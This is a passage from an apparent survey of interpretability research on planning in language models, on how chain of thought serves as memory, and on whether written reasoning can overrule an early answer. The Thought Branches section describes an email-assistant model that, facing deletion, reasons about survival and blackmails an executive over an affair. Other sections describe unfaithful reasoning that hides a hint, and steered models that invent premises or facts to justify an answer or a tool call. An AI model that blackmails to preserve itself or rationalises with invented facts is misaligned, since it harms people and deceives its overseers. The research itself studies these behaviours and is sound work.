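In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced this process in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their couplets is "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". They found the following sequence in the larger models.

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning for the rhyme.
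2. A few words before the end, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse become active.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line.
4. Attention brings features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes "laid".

To check this account, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features from step 2 on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly. The rhyme rate fell below 20% in all but the smallest model. When they instead strengthened these features near the start of the line, the rhyme came more than two tokens early.

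They found little evidence that the rhyme shaped the words before it. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the 8B and 14B models, and it also changed the middle of the second line. But when they kept steering and supplied the middle words themselves, the models reached the new rhyme as often with the original middle words as with the altered ones.

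This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models, but the difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place. These are strong cues to the rhyme, so any hint in the middle words might have made no difference. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so even a weak hint could have had a visible effect. Both results fit a model whose middle words hint slightly at the rhyme and whose last word depends mostly on looking back.

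Jacopin tested whether the Haiku result extends to four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the line break's activations at every layer gave the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. With steering at the line break, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. Jacopin reads these results as limiting how far the Haiku finding extends, not as refuting it.

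### Planning one word ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test, because the model needs to plan only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the 14B model did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

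Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" already active at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, while multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the models had failed. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have a weaker version of the same mechanism. The effect mostly disappeared when all the other features were held fixed, so the noun features work mainly by activating other features that favour "an" rather than by raising its probability directly.

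Similar information is present in ordinary prose. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained probes on Wikipedia sentences at the point where the model chooses between "a" and "an". In late layers, the probes predicted the word after the article with up to about 90% agreement, counting a match anywhere in the top five. They did much worse at random points in the text.

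The article already in the text can also stop a model from writing the noun it planned. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, larger models produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time. With the wrong article, even the best models produced that noun, despite the clash, only 30 to 40% of the time.

Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left when 4 of 7 are lost. The usual answer begins "Now there are 3". Steering the model at the question mark made it write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of samples and "1" instead of "3" in 58%. The new verb might have caused the new number, so they also wrote "is" into the prompt and ran the model without steering. It never answered "1", so the written verb alone can't explain the changed answer for this prompt. But steering rarely changed the number in their other examples.

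### Why readable information may not be a plan

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for plans that cover a whole response. They trained small probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes had some success predicting the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution and the animal that would appear in a story. They could also predict which option a model would choose after a short explanation. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes.

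Dong and colleagues describe this as planning but leave open whether the models use the information. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They repeated the probing, then replaced all the activations at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of stories in every model, and usually the original animal stayed.

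This patch covers only one position, so the model could still recover its original animal from the story's opening sentence or from something it stored earlier in the prompt. The result counts against a decisive plan at the position where the probe worked, but it doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere.

A probe can predict a model's later output even if the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, although the model needs only the last number to continue. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the probe may also have learned to work out the answer on its own. For example, it might learn that requests for twenty items get long responses, even if no part of the model uses an estimate of length.

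Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the prompt fixed the whole response. Since a model's activations almost surely identify its prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle predict every word by computing the response itself. Their probes were much too small for that, yet they performed above chance on new datasets. This makes it likely that the activations contain information about the response in a fairly accessible form, but it doesn't show that later parts of the model use it.

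Dong and colleagues also applied their probes during the response. Their accuracy in predicting the story animals and whether an answer would be correct started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan followed by more local writing. The couplet probes suggest that the information may instead stay at the prompt, with the model retrieving it at later positions only when needed. The rise at the end could also come from the text, which by then contains more clues.

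### From one line to a long response

Looking back is easy in a couplet because one written word fixes the rhyme, and the model needs that rhyme again about eight tokens later. An essay or a program may have to follow an aim for thousands of tokens, and usually no single word determines that aim.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines a slightly longer task, with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always got the length right for targets below 11 words. For longer targets, its errors grew slowly, reaching a median of just under four words for 24-word sentences. But the prompt states both the length and the last word, so the model can look them up at any point.

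The mechanisms found in verse may not carry over to other tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that move rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that Qwen3 models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with common ones such as choosing an article ("a" or "an"). The five heads that Ma and Rui found could therefore be irrelevant outside verse.

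A couplet also cannot show how a model keeps an aim that the text doesn't reveal, because the word that sets the rhyme is always in the text. The second line is too short to add much evidence about where the text is going. In a long response, the model's earlier sentences provide more and more of that evidence, and some may state the plan outright.

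## How does a chain of thought serve as memory for the steps that follow?

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can state its plans and intermediate results in the text. This chain of thought lets the model carry out more operations in sequence than one forward pass allows, and it stores results that later positions can read.

### Why writing adds computation

Within one forward pass, the network can do many operations in parallel, but if each operation needs the result of the one before, a long calculation runs out of layers. When the model writes a result as a token, that result returns to the first layer as input, so the calculation can continue through all the layers again.

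Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can compute. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that each compute "and", "or" or "not". Without the intermediate tokens, the transformer can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step seems to need the previous result. A few layers were enough when the transformers wrote out the steps, but without written steps they needed a great many layers or failed.

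*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from a chain of thought depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n. If it grows only as log n, the transformer gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of tokens, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

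The claim that transformers can't do these things without writing out intermediate steps rests on widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The proofs also assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them.

In these proofs, the extra computation depends on using the text as memory. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so each token it writes records one step of the machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how it finds the symbol now under the head:

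1. It adds up the earlier head movements to get the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

No token contains the whole tape. At each step, the transformer reconstructs the part it needs from the record of earlier steps.

### Multiplying 17 by 24

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. It has written "340 + 68 =" and is about to write the total. If we treat each number as one token for simplicity, the model has to read 340, 68 and the plus sign through attention at the equals sign. It doesn't need 17 or 24, because "340 + 68 =" is enough to get 408.

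Now suppose someone changes 68 to 86 and runs the model on the changed text. If the model relies on the written numbers, it will answer 426. But the question is still in the text, so the model could detect the mistake. Since 7 × 4 is 28, the product must end in 8, and 426 doesn't. The model could then work out 17 × 4 again.

The cache may also contain a clue to the original number. The plus sign comes before the changed number, so the change doesn't affect the activations at the plus sign, which led the model to predict 68. The model would be unable to recover the number only if nothing left in the text determined it, for example if it had come from a tool's output that the program had since deleted.

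Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, made changes like this in the written steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to do long multiplication. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as expected if it was using the written digit. In another, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while it was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed accordingly, but the result of the step stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues think the model had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, so it could ignore the digits it had written. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason that a change did not have the expected effect.

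The model did just as well when Zhu and colleagues trained it on steps that contained only numbers and symbols, so the stored results mattered more than the words around them. But each result has to be close enough to the one before for the model to compute it. In a second task, the model searched a grid for the path with the largest sum, storing its results as vectors instead of digits. When Zhu and colleagues made it skip some results, leaving up to three operations between one stored result and the next, it failed on nearly all values with more than two digits.

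General-purpose models differ in how they handle a wrong number. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) found that they typically carry an early error through to the end. But in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), some models labeled the wrong number a typo and recomputed it, while others continued despite the contradiction. A model may therefore fail to correct an earlier step even when the text contains enough information to do so.

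### Fresh reasoning and old notes

A chain of thought can help a model by letting it work something out just before it acts, or by keeping a conclusion it reached earlier. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated these two benefits in a small simulated file system. A model acting as an agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching any locked file, and must leave a fourth file, a report, locked at the end.

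The agent sees at the start which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out the current locks from the history of events and commands, which stays in the prompt in every condition.

Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier writing stayed in the prompt. The table shows the violation rate, which is the percentage of attempts to move or delete an available file that targeted a locked one. In the second column, the agent does not reason, and only its earlier commands stay in the prompt. In the other columns, it reasons before every command.

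| Model and length of task | No reasoning | Reasons, only commands kept | Reasons, visible replies kept | Reasons, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B in the shorter task, reasoning before each command lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping it helped more in the longer task, where it lowered the rate by 2.8 points.

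Keeping the earlier reasoning did save work, however. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn with everything kept, compared with about 8,300 with only its commands kept. Without its earlier reasoning, the model probably works out the locks again from the history and gets about the same result at greater length.

Old notes also helped when the agent had to act without fresh reasoning. On 400 saved decisions, keeping all the old notes cut violations per 100 decisions from 5.25 to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the drop came from the agent doing less. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files with old notes alone, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without them.

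#### Why the content of the reasoning matters

To find out what makes fresh reasoning useful, Mouseli and Moayedi took another 400 saved prompts for each model and changed only the text just before the command. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning reduced the share of attempts that were violations from 49% to 6%. When an equal number of dots replaced the reasoning, the share was 47%, so extra tokens alone did not help. Reasoning written for a different history raised the share to 82%.

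Giving Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every file's lock status and location lowered its violation rate only to 32%, and the number of violations did not fall because the agent made more attempts. Most of its mistakes without reasoning were not failures to keep track of changes. In the main runs, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history explicitly described as locked and that had not changed since.

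The theory that reasoning helps by adding computation explains little of this result. Working out the state of a lock after several switches only requires knowing whether the number of switches is odd or even, and Li and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this without writing anything. Fresh reasoning seems to help mainly by connecting the state of the files to what the agent should do next.

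Swapping the reasoning between two histories supports this. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and had the model reason about each. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it wrote for that history, but it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version. With the same reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was actually unlocked, so the history made almost no difference to the choice. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly. But for files whose lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning changed what Qwen3-8B did and had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

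Changing only the explicit statements about the lock had almost no effect, and altered whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. One edited chain listed a file as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent left it alone. In the multiplication example, changing one digit changed the answer because the next step used that digit. Here, the command depends on the conclusion, which the edit left in place.

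#### When notes go out of date

Stored conclusions can also mislead a model when they are out of date. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 decisions where it had earlier noted, correctly, that a file was unlocked, then told it that the file's lock had just switched. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning afresh, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases if it could read its notes and in 10 if it couldn't. The notes made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 17 cases with them and 20 without.

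Mouseli and Moayedi also included cases where the switch unlocked the file, and measured how far each agent's choices shifted in the right direction after the announcement. On a scale where 1 is a perfect response and 0 is no net response, agents with notes but no fresh reasoning scored 0.07 and 0.11. Fresh reasoning raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.31.

Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had already switched at least once, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. It may have confused the new announcement with an earlier one. Labelling each announcement with the command it followed halved these errors in a rerun, from 26 to 13. A model can therefore make mistakes when it re-derives something from the text, even if the text contains all the necessary information.

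The "memory" in the paper's title means reasoning kept from earlier turns. Within a turn, the command depends heavily on reasoning the model has just written, so that text is also memory in a wider sense. The history is text too, and the agent can use it to replace a lost conclusion. In Hangman, by contrast, deleting the private reasoning ruined the game because the secret word appeared nowhere else. Mouseli and Moayedi note that old reasoning may matter more when a program deletes or summarises the history, as many agent programs do. They tested only two small models from one developer on one simple task, so old reasoning could matter more or less in other models and tasks.

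### What comes back after a deletion

If a model can rebuild a lost conclusion, deleting a sentence from its chain of thought should often make no lasting difference. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested this on 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They cut each solution just before a given sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and checked whether each replacement sentence had a similar meaning to the original.

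A sentence is called overdetermined if a model given the text before it would usually write something equivalent. Calculations and restatements of the problem were often overdetermined. After "17 × 4 =", for example, 68 is almost the only sensible continuation. For plans and expressions of doubt, the model more often wrote something different.

In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would have missed this effect, because it hadn't yet done the calculation. Once the model has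 written a plan like this, the calculations that carry it out may be largely predictable.

Checking only the next sentence can miss an idea that comes back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many deletions it takes to get rid of an idea. In their test scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, then computed a resilience score for individual sentences as follows.

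1. They choose a sentence, such as a plan to threaten Kyle, and set the count to zero.
2. They cut the chain just before that sentence and have the model continue from there.
3. They convert the sentences into vectors that represent their meaning and find the new sentence closest to the chosen one.
4. If the two are similar enough, the idea has come back. They add one to the count and return to step 2, this time cutting just before the new sentence.
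5. They stop when no new sentence is similar enough or when they reach a maximum number of rounds. The final count is the resilience score.

If a sentence is deleted from a chain of thought and its idea returns when the model continues, the text before the cut must have been enough to produce that idea, because the model no longer has access to the deleted words or their cache entries.

The test can't show when the model worked out the idea. The model might work it out again after the cut, or it might read a plan it formed while processing the emails, since the cache entries for the emails are unchanged. A vague or common sentence could also reappear by coincidence.

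Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of deletion. Important plans were harder to remove. Macar and colleagues measured each sentence's effect by comparing the model's final actions when the sentence was present with its actions in runs where nothing similar ever came back. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was only about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation statements and larger for plans. Measuring the effect of a single deletion had hidden this contrast, because a deleted plan seems to have made no difference if the model soon writes it again.

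Plans are hard to remove in this study, whereas *Thought Anchors* found that they often change after one deletion. These findings are compatible because a plan can disappear from its original place and return a few sentences later. Bogdan and colleagues looked for an equivalent sentence in the same place, while Macar and colleagues looked for one anywhere in what followed. The tasks also differ. The emails point strongly towards using the affair as leverage, whereas a mathematics problem may allow several approaches.

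#### How later sentences use a written plan

Bogdan and colleagues also looked at which sentences the model attends to later. Some attention heads repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Calculations received little of this attention, but the measure left out sentences fewer than four apart, so it would miss a result such as 68 that the model uses straight away. Disabling 512 of these heads, about a quarter of the model's total, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%, so the heads that focus on particular sentences matter somewhat more than others.

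Adding a sentence can have little effect if the rest of the text still supports the old plan. Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the blackmail chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains changed the blackmail rate little on average. Sentences that the model itself generated at the point of insertion often had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The same text produces the same activations whoever wrote it, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the surrounding text.

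#### Keeping a hint that the text never mentions

The text can also preserve information without stating it. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue.

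The model chose the hinted answer more often as the researchers copied more of the chain. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so the hint could only have influenced the answer through the copied sentences. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, including whether to reconsider. In the original chains, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

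## If the model leaned towards an answer before reasoning, can the written reasoning overrule it?

A model sometimes leans towards an answer from the question alone, before it writes any reasoning. It may then write several sentences of reasoning and give the answer it would have given anyway, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. The final answer could come from the early lean or from the written reasoning. The two usually agree, so researchers have to make them conflict to find out which matters more.

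Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that later experiments followed in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue, and the tasks ranked in nearly the same order by how much the answer depended on the reasoning. On most tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter one did, probably because the larger model could more often answer without it.

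These tests compare texts and answers. They can't show what the model had already computed when it started to reason.

### An answer that a probe can read in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. All five had training in following instructions but not in reasoning at length. They answered four kinds of yes/no question:

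- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether a conclusion follows from a short description, such as the order of three books on a shelf
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon for 500 training questions in each task. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

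w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the activation at the colon pointed in the direction w. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUC was above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task where written reasoning could help most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. This suggests that the model works out many of these answers while it writes.

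Cox and colleagues think the probes pick up general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which are enough to predict the answer in context. A high AUC therefore doesn't mean that the model has stored the sentence "my answer is no". Once a model has detected the iPhone, it leans towards one answer, but the reasoning it writes could still lead to another.

### Removing the reasoning, or replacing it with a false argument

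To test how firmly the models held these answers, Cox and colleagues edited 50 correct responses for each model and task in two ways. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model complete "So the best answer is:". In the second, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the reasoning, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

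The table shows the range across the five models for each task.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by false argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to 12 | 2 to 14 | 52 to 78 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to 24 | 0 to 20 | 18 to 40 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 10 to 38 |
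| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 7 to 11 | 10 to 52 | 16 to 54 |

Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But on Anachronisms, a false argument changed most answers in every model, which suggests that the models hadn't settled on those answers for good before reasoning. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B changed 6% of its answers after the ellipsis and 78% after the false argument.

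Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model gives it by default but text that argues against it can overrule it. How easily this happens depends on the task. On the questions about social acceptability, the probe worked just as well as on Anachronisms, but most answers didn't change after the false argument. How well a probe can read the early answer is therefore a poor guide to how easily the text can overrule it.

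The ellipsis test is limited evidence about memory, because the question is still in the prompt. The model can work out the answer when it reaches "So the best answer is:", whether or not it had done so at the earlier colon. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its logical deduction answers after the ellipsis, although the probe's AUC at the earlier colon was only 0.69. The model may have stored those answers in a form that a simple probe can't detect, or it may have derived them just before giving them.

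The ellipsis can also lower accuracy by itself. On sports questions, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its correct answers, which left it right about half the time. It was right 78% of the time when asked to answer without reasoning. The unusual format probably explains part of that gap.

The false arguments have a similar complication. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer followed from the reasoning, so a model could give the answer a false argument implied just by continuing the pattern. The text would still have outweighed the early lean, but that wouldn't mean the model had reconsidered the question.

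Larger models trained to reason at length also change their answers when the reasoning text argues against them. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 50 requests for lists that nearly always include a certain item. Asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, models name Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers inserted a thought into the model's private reasoning, such as that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups have misused his name, and let the model continue. The expected item then appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 14% of Qwen3-8B's and 7% of Qwen3-235B's. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the figures were 26%, 8% and 8%.

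This shows that text can overrule a near-certain default, but the test makes that easy. The planted thought is worded as a decision, and there is no single correct list of great scientists, so the models could leave out Einstein without stating anything false. On Anachronisms, by contrast, the false arguments led models to wrong answers.

### When the model writes the argument itself

In these experiments, someone other than the model supplied the contrary text. Without that intervention, a model writes its own reasoning, and its initial lean towards an answer can also influence which considerations it writes down.

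In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied this with a single question. A user wants to get a car washed at a place 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10. With up to 4,096 tokens for its response, including the reasoning, it still recommended walking in 85 to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the system prompt.

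In one response Jo describes, the written reasoning compares walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentions that the car might already be near the car wash but never settles where the car is. Written reasoning can't overrule the model's initial leaning if it leaves out the decisive argument. But 9 of the 10 correct answers came from responses with extended reasoning, so the model sometimes found the argument by itself.

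Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in five of six responses that went on to say "drive". Jo interprets this to mean that walking is the default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The evidence for this is thin, because the oracle's "walk" answers could easily be errors. In a control where the activations came from the recommendation to walk itself, it identified that recommendation in only 11 of 16 cases.

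On harder questions, there may be no early answer to overrule. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are much larger than the models in Cox and colleagues' main experiments. To predict the final answer at different points in the reasoning, they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and they also trained probes that combine activations from all the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, both methods predicted the final answer well from the beginning. On graduate-level science questions, their predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, so the written steps seem to produce the answer in such cases.

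*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) traces the same process step by step in three families of reasoning models. At some point, often within a single step, the probability of the final answer becomes nearly fixed. Before that point, the models often have a moderately confident guess that they later revise, and cutting the text short or changing its numbers can change the answer. The text after that point has little effect on the answer, and in some setups it makes up as much as 87% of the reasoning. Written steps can therefore overrule an early guess, but most of a long chain may come too late to do so.

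### Steering towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction w influences the answer or only predicts it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer. At the layer where the probe worked best, they added a multiple of w at every position after the prompt, positive to steer towards "yes" and negative to steer towards "no". For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Strong steering with random vectors changed up to about half the answers, as would be expected if it had reduced the model to guessing. Steering along w changed more answers in every model and task, and the difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

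To study what the models wrote when their answers flipped, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check whether each response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises.

In the first, which they call confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One prompt said that Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada and that Mel finished above Ada. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was steered towards answering "yes" to whether Ada came first, it wrote that Ada had finished above Mel, and its conclusion followed from this reversed fact.

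In the second, called non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In one example, the prompt stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether it was plausible that they were. Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes were the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

An invented premise suggests that the edit influenced the answer by changing the text. Once the model has written that Ada finished above Mel, its text implies "yes", and it might give that answer even if the steering stopped there. But the edit could also have influenced the answer separately from the text, so confabulation is consistent with this route but doesn't establish it. The false-argument experiment shows roughly how much the text can influence the answer without steering. On Anachronisms, misleading text alone was usually enough to change the answer.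 On social acceptability, it usually wasn't, so the steered flips there probably depend more on the edit itself.

Non-entailment, where the final answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning, suggests that steering can change the answer without going through the text. The sentence about limes supports the right answer, so it can't be what made the model give the wrong one. Cox and colleagues use such cases to argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the content of the reasoning.

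But they steered at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the answer. The edit may simply have made "implausible" more probable when the model had to choose. If they had stopped steering just before the final sentence, the model might have read its own correct premises and answered correctly. They acknowledge this and suggest that test for future work. The steering also began after the colon, so it never changed the activations in which the probe had found the early answer. The experiment shows that w can influence the answer, but it leaves open whether an answer formed before the reasoning normally persists through it by this route.

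Many of the flipped responses fit neither pattern. To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it label a random sample of 200 twice, and it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. In the first pass, it found 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments, but 108 responses had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Such responses became more common with stronger steering, and some were close to gibberish. The two patterns therefore come from responses in which the model could still reason coherently, and we can infer little from them about the rest.

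### Steering models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The probe was less accurate than in the smaller models on every task except Anachronisms, where its AUC again exceeded 0.9. Even on Anachronisms, steering changed a negligible share of answers compared with the random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models mostly decide on their answers in the chain of thought, because their training rewards reasoning that leads to good answers. The final answer would then depend more on the written tokens and less on the model's initial leaning.

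They offer this as speculation, and the failure could also be technical. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique.

Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service. On two benchmarks, a probe could predict this decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. The probes did worse early in the reasoning but were almost perfect by its end. The decision predicted before the reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be real changes of decision, and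 others may be errors by the earlier probe.

The researchers then built a steering vector from the activations before the reasoning, in the same way as Cox and colleagues. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A vector for an unrelated true/false decision did not reverse any.

In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the request was for music, not volume. It then concluded that the user must have wanted the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

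This kind of rationalisation was common when the steering pushed towards calling a tool. On one benchmark, two judging models gave the same classification to 58 of Qwen3-4B's reversed decisions. In 53, the steered response justified the call with invented facts or intentions. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's early decision more easily when the model reasoned in writing, whereas reasoning that acted as an independent check should have made the decision harder to flip. At the strongest setting, steering towards a tool call worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it on one benchmark, and in 53% and 27% on the other. Steering away from a call was also more effective with reasoning. Later sentences may have built on the steered ones, so that the text reinforced the edit. But a response with reasoning also contains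 more tokens, and the researchers steered all of them as well as the prompt. As with Cox and colleagues' results, we can't tell how much of the effect passed through the text.

### Right answers from wrong chains

A model might also write faulty reasoning while its activations still contain the information it needs for the right answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) looked for such cases in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, testing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on school mathematics problems.

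1. They had a model solve a problem step by step and saved the activations at every token of its reasoning.
2. They gave it the same problem with an instruction to state only the final number.
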